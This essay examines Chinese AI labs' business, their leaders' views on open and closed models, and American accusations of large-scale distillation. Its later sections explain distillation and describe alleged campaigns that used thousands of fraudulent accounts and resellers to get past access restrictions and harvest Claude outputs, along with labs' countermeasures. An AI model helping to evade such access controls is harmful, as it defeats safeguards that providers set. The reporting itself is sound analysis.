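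Liang has been more consistent about chips than about talent. In 2024 he said DeepSeek's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In May 2026, with 50 billion yuan on the way, he said the purchasing department would be doing superbly if it managed to spend 20 billion that year. DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei can at first supply only about 16,000 and has raised the price, according to 动察Beating. ChinaTalk reports that Liang also told the investors DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant" chips, presumably American ones that the export rules forbid.

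Elsewhere in the transcript he says that DeepSeek doesn't lack money or resources and that only the team could stop it. He was trying to reassure investors when he said this, and the chip orders are better evidence.

### What DeepSeek sells when the weights are free

DeepSeek earns nothing when another company runs DeepSeek's published models on its own machines, because the licence allows free commercial use. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek is protected because others find it hard to run the models as cheaply as it does.

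Size is part of the reason. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 1.6 terabytes, so a host needs twenty chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. The model also uses only a small part of its parameters for any one token, so many of the chips sit idle unless the host has many users and spreads their requests well. A host with few customers pays for the same twenty chips but earns much less from them. Keeping the chips busy takes engineers who have done it before, and their know-how is one thing that still protects a company after it publishes its model.

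DeepSeek therefore sells the service of running the model, mostly to businesses that pay by the token. In a February 2025 analysis cited by ChinaTalk, the company calculated R1's revenue at $562,027 a day and its profit at 545% of cost, which implies costs of about $87,000 a day. The calculation assumed that everyone paid full price, but many people used the free app, so actual revenue was lower. Liang said that customers would use almost as many tokens if DeepSeek doubled its price. If he is right, other hosts were not offering the same model for much less.

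DeepSeek's business is still small. It took in 475 million yuan (about $70 million) from January to July 2026 and lost 715 million yuan, according to 动察Beating. At that pace, its annual revenue would be about $120 million, well short of the few hundred million Liang mentioned to investors in May. The second funding round valued the company at 500 billion yuan before the new investment, roughly 600 times that annual revenue.

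## What other Chinese lab leaders say, and the dispute over copying

Several leaders of China's other AI labs are less confident than Liang. They say that Chinese companies are good at catching up but have yet to lead. Two of the best-known leaders once argued nearly the opposite of Liang's case against closed source. American companies and officials say that part of the catching up was copying.

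### The Tsinghua summit, January 2026

On 10 January 2026 three of these leaders spoke together at a summit organised by a Tsinghua University laboratory. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* translates their discussion. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who had just taken Zhipu AI public in Hong Kong, was the most pessimistic. He said the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed, despite the popularity of China's open models. His reason, given in his own speech that day, was that American labs keep most of their models closed, so outsiders cannot see everything they have.

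Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within three to five years, and called that optimistic. He estimated that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute. They could use much of it on the next generation of models, while Chinese labs used most of theirs on work they had already promised. He thought having fewer resources had one benefit, because it forces a lab to tune its algorithms and hardware together. He also recalled that Alibaba missed a chance in 2021, when its chip designers asked him which model design would matter in three years. He did not dare to commit himself, though the answer turned out to be the transformer, which everyone was already using.

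Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, thought it "highly likely" that a Chinese lab would take the lead. Once somebody has shown that a technical path works, he said, Chinese teams quickly reproduce it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. But to lead, they would need better chips, business customers willing to pay, and more people prepared to bet on unproven ideas. He said Chinese labs put far less into uncertain areas such as long-term memory than into methods that already work. He also said they care too much about test scores, though he exempted DeepSeek. When the moderator asked who would find the next big idea, he named OpenAI.

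Yao's optimism, like Liang's remark about moats, rests on the belief that followers can reproduce what a leader has done. Yao's list of weaknesses shows the limit of that belief, because someone else has to work out how to do it first.

Two weeks later Lin's colleague Zhou Jingren, the technology chief of Alibaba's cloud business, gave a much more optimistic account on state television. In Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, he says that Chinese models have gone from followers to the global first tier in two years. Lin's estimate deserves more weight because it was unfavourable to his employer and he gave it to fellow researchers, while Zhou was on a panel with Alibaba's customers.

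### The defenders of closed source

Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, told his staff in April 2024 that closed models would stay ahead, and not just temporarily. He argued that closed models earn money, which pays for the chips and people that keep them ahead. Liang said almost exactly the opposite three months later.

Baidu changed course in February 2025, weeks after R1 came out, and published its Ernie 4.5 models that June. Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much publishing its best models helps adoption, but he did not say that open models had caught up. In November 2025, Baidu kept the weights of its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, private.

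Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, told Tencent News in early 2024 that it would probably make no sense for a company with a leading model to release it openly, and that companies that had fallen behind were more likely to do so. Moonshot began publishing its largest models in July 2025, which by Yang's reasoning is what a company that had fallen behind would do.

Moonshot also had a practical reason to publish Kimi K3's weights. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, points out in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on chips that Moonshot could never buy.

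Yan Junjie of MiniMax told the Chinese outlet LatePost in January 2025 that if he could choose again, he would publish the company's models from the first day. Tiezhen Wang, who worked with Chinese labs for the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says in AI Proem's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping* that before DeepSeek, companies tended to publish models that were not very good and thought of keeping good ones private.

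Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, told Reuters in March 2025 that China's lag had shrunk from six to nine months to about three in some core technologies. His estimate was more optimistic than the seven-month average that Epoch AI later measured. When he spoke to Reuters, his company had already given up training the largest models and was selling services built on DeepSeek's, so he had a stake in DeepSeek's reputation.

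ByteDance still keeps its flagship Doubao models closed. When it launched Doubao 1.5 Pro in January 2025, it said it had used no data generated by any other model. It had reason to be explicit, because The Verge had reported in December 2023 that the company was using OpenAI's models to develop its own, and OpenAI had suspended ByteDance's account. ByteDance replied that it had used some GPT-generated data early on and had removed it from its training data by mid-2023.

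### Four ways to learn from a rival

A lab can learn from a rival by reading its papers, hiring its people, training on its model's outputs or stealing its secrets. Labs openly read each other's papers and hire each other's people. Yao came to Tencent from OpenAI, and ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google to lead research at its Seed lab. Training on a rival's outputs usually breaks the seller's terms of use, but whether it breaks any law is unsettled. Theft means taking code, documents or weights that the owner never released. In January 2026, for example, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI systems.

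The leaders' statements address only part of the dispute over copying. ByteDance denied training one of its models on other models' outputs, but said nothing about papers or hiring. Yao acknowledged imitation when talking about reproducing a proven path, but didn't say how it happens. None of the three speakers at Tsinghua discussed training on a rival's outputs.

American officials tend to equate collecting a model's outputs with theft. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese labs of deceptively using false accounts to collect answers from their models, but not of breaking in and taking the weights.

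### What distillation can transfer

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A lab sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token. Training lowers this quantity, called the loss:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the question, *y*ₜ is token number *t* of the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability that the student gives that token after seeing the question and the teacher's earlier tokens. A token to which the student assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it assigned 1% adds 4.6. The student therefore changes most where it would have written something else. A lab can also use the teacher to write practice problems or grade the student's attempts.

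Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek did so with R1, and the R1 paper measures the effect unusually clearly. The researchers trained two copies of the same small model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. They trained one by reinforcement learning and the other on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that DeepSeek had generated while building R1. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, the distilled copy scored 72.6%, well above the 47.0% of the copy trained by reinforcement learning but below R1's 79.8%.

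*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues, 2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers mostly picked up its style and barely improved on tasks that the examples did not cover, although human raters liked the results. A model needs broad knowledge of its own before another model's answers can help it much, but a strong model may need very few examples. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reported a large gain in competition mathematics from training on only 1,000 worked solutions by a Google model.

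The worked reasoning is the most valuable part of a model's output because it contains the steps as well as the answer, so American labs hide or summarise it. But rivals can't get the teacher model's network design, its training code or the engineering that makes it cheap to run from its answers, however many they collect.

### The accusations

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek distilled its models, but it gave no figures. In a February 2026 memo to a US congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American labs.

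That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic's much longer *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, names more companies and gives larger counts.

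| Lab | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

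The September report also accuses SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses and the technical details attached to each request, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also said it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The claims are specific, but Anthropic has not published the records behind them. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February post to argue for chip export controls.

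Anthropic's most surprising allegation is that over ten days Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and showed customers the answers as Kimi's. It alleges that DeepSeek did the same with selected requests from users of coding tools. Liang had told his investors in May that DeepSeek's service runs the same model it publishes. If Anthropic is right, some customers got an American model instead, and someone testing Kimi or DeepSeek through the company's own service could be testing Claude without knowing it. Testers can avoid this by running the published weights themselves.

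The US government went further than either company. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development and "not merely a supplement". They say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3.

At least eight of the twelve models the agencies listed came out after R1's release in January 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek updated several times that year. But their list cannot explain how the original R1 matched o1.

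On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot too, of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

### The replies

DeepSeek answered most fully in the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, along with the reviewers' questions and DeepSeek's replies. The company wrote that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It admitted that the web pages used to train the base model, V3-Base, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not deliberately added such text in the last phase of V3-Base's training.

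As further evidence, DeepSeek used the same reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-7B, a small model released in June 2024, before any lab had sold a reasoning model. The trained model did far better than GPT-4o at competition mathematics, so the method can work without a reasoning model to copy. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, told Nature that he could not be completely certain but found the rebuttal convincing, partly because other labs had since got good results with the method.

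This answer covers R1 and its base model and does not address Anthropic's charges, which concern later activity. TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* ("Kimi accused of having Claude answer for it").

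The Chinese government has been more willing to respond. In July it insisted that China's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In September the Commerce Ministry said the American government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) ("Anthropic says Chinese models leaked Chinese users' data to its model for distillation").

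Others dispute that distillation is wrong. Wang told AI Proem that labs everywhere learn from one another's models, and that DeepSeek chose R1's permissive licence so that others could distil it. He doubts that a company should be able to forbid training on text its model wrote, since the model learned from other people's writing. Fortune (2026) noted alongside Anthropic's complaint that the company had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. These points don't excuse the use of false accounts, but they weaken the case for calling distillation theft.

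### Kimi K3 and the fifteen days

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with outputs from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several AI researchers called the charge political or reckless and noted the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

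The joke is a fair answer to the idea that all of K3 came from Fable. But Fable could still have played a smaller role, because a lab can fine-tune a nearly finished model on new examples in days. Moonshot may also have had access to Fable for longer. Lawfare (October 2026) reports that the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and that they returned on 1 July. Fable 5 was presumably one of them, in which case it was already on sale before 12 June.

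Anthropic's own September report is better evidence against Kratsios's version. Anthropic writes that the campaigns it traced to Chinese labs targeted its Opus models and only one distillation case involved Fable or its sister model Mythos. The only attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes is Zhipu's, which failed. Yet the three security agencies repeated in September that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data for K3.

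### How much of the catching up distillation explains

Nobody has published an experiment that trains the same large model with and without a rival's outputs, which would settle this. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February come to 300 million tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 50,000 times as many. But a lab would use such data for fine-tuning, and DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 fine-tuning examples for R1. The 12.1 million exchanges of July 2026 are fifteen times as many.

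Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains in coding, reasoning and agent work from fewer exchanges than the labs collected. That is plausible, given how much DeepSeek's small models gained from R1. This suggests that distillation did little for R1 but may have helped the coding agents of 2026 considerably. Distillation cannot account for latent attention or DeepSeek's low running costs, and American labs have been able to use those published methods too.

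Kimi K3's poor results at hacking may also be evidence of distillation, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests as an explanation. A model trained on another model's answers learns little about hacking if the other model refuses to discuss it, and Zhipu gave up on Fable because of its safeguards against such use. But Moonshot may have focused on other skills, and Anthropic reports that distilled models can gain dangerous skills even from examples that hardly mention them.

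Neither Anthropic's reports nor the three agencies' list of six companies includes ByteDance. This is consistent with ByteDance's claim that it avoids rivals' outputs, but does not prove it. Even if the claim is true, ByteDance has far more money and chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot, so its progress would not show that they could do without distillation.

To the extent that distillation explains how Chinese labs are catching up, Liang is right that a closed lab's advantage is temporary, but for a reason he did not give. Competitors can train their models on the outputs of the product the lab sells. The lab can slow this down. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning and requires some users to prove their identity. The American agencies advise labs to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers.

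### Models that outsiders cannot query

A lab can prevent distillation by keeping a model to itself, because rivals then cannot collect its answers. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Rivals could still learn about such a model by hiring the people who built it or by stealing it.

Companies may keep more models internal. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal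 does not make it safe.

The employees' reason is safety rather than competition, but the effect on rivals would be the same. The lab would also lose the sales that help pay for its chips, and that revenue was Robin Li's main argument for closed source.
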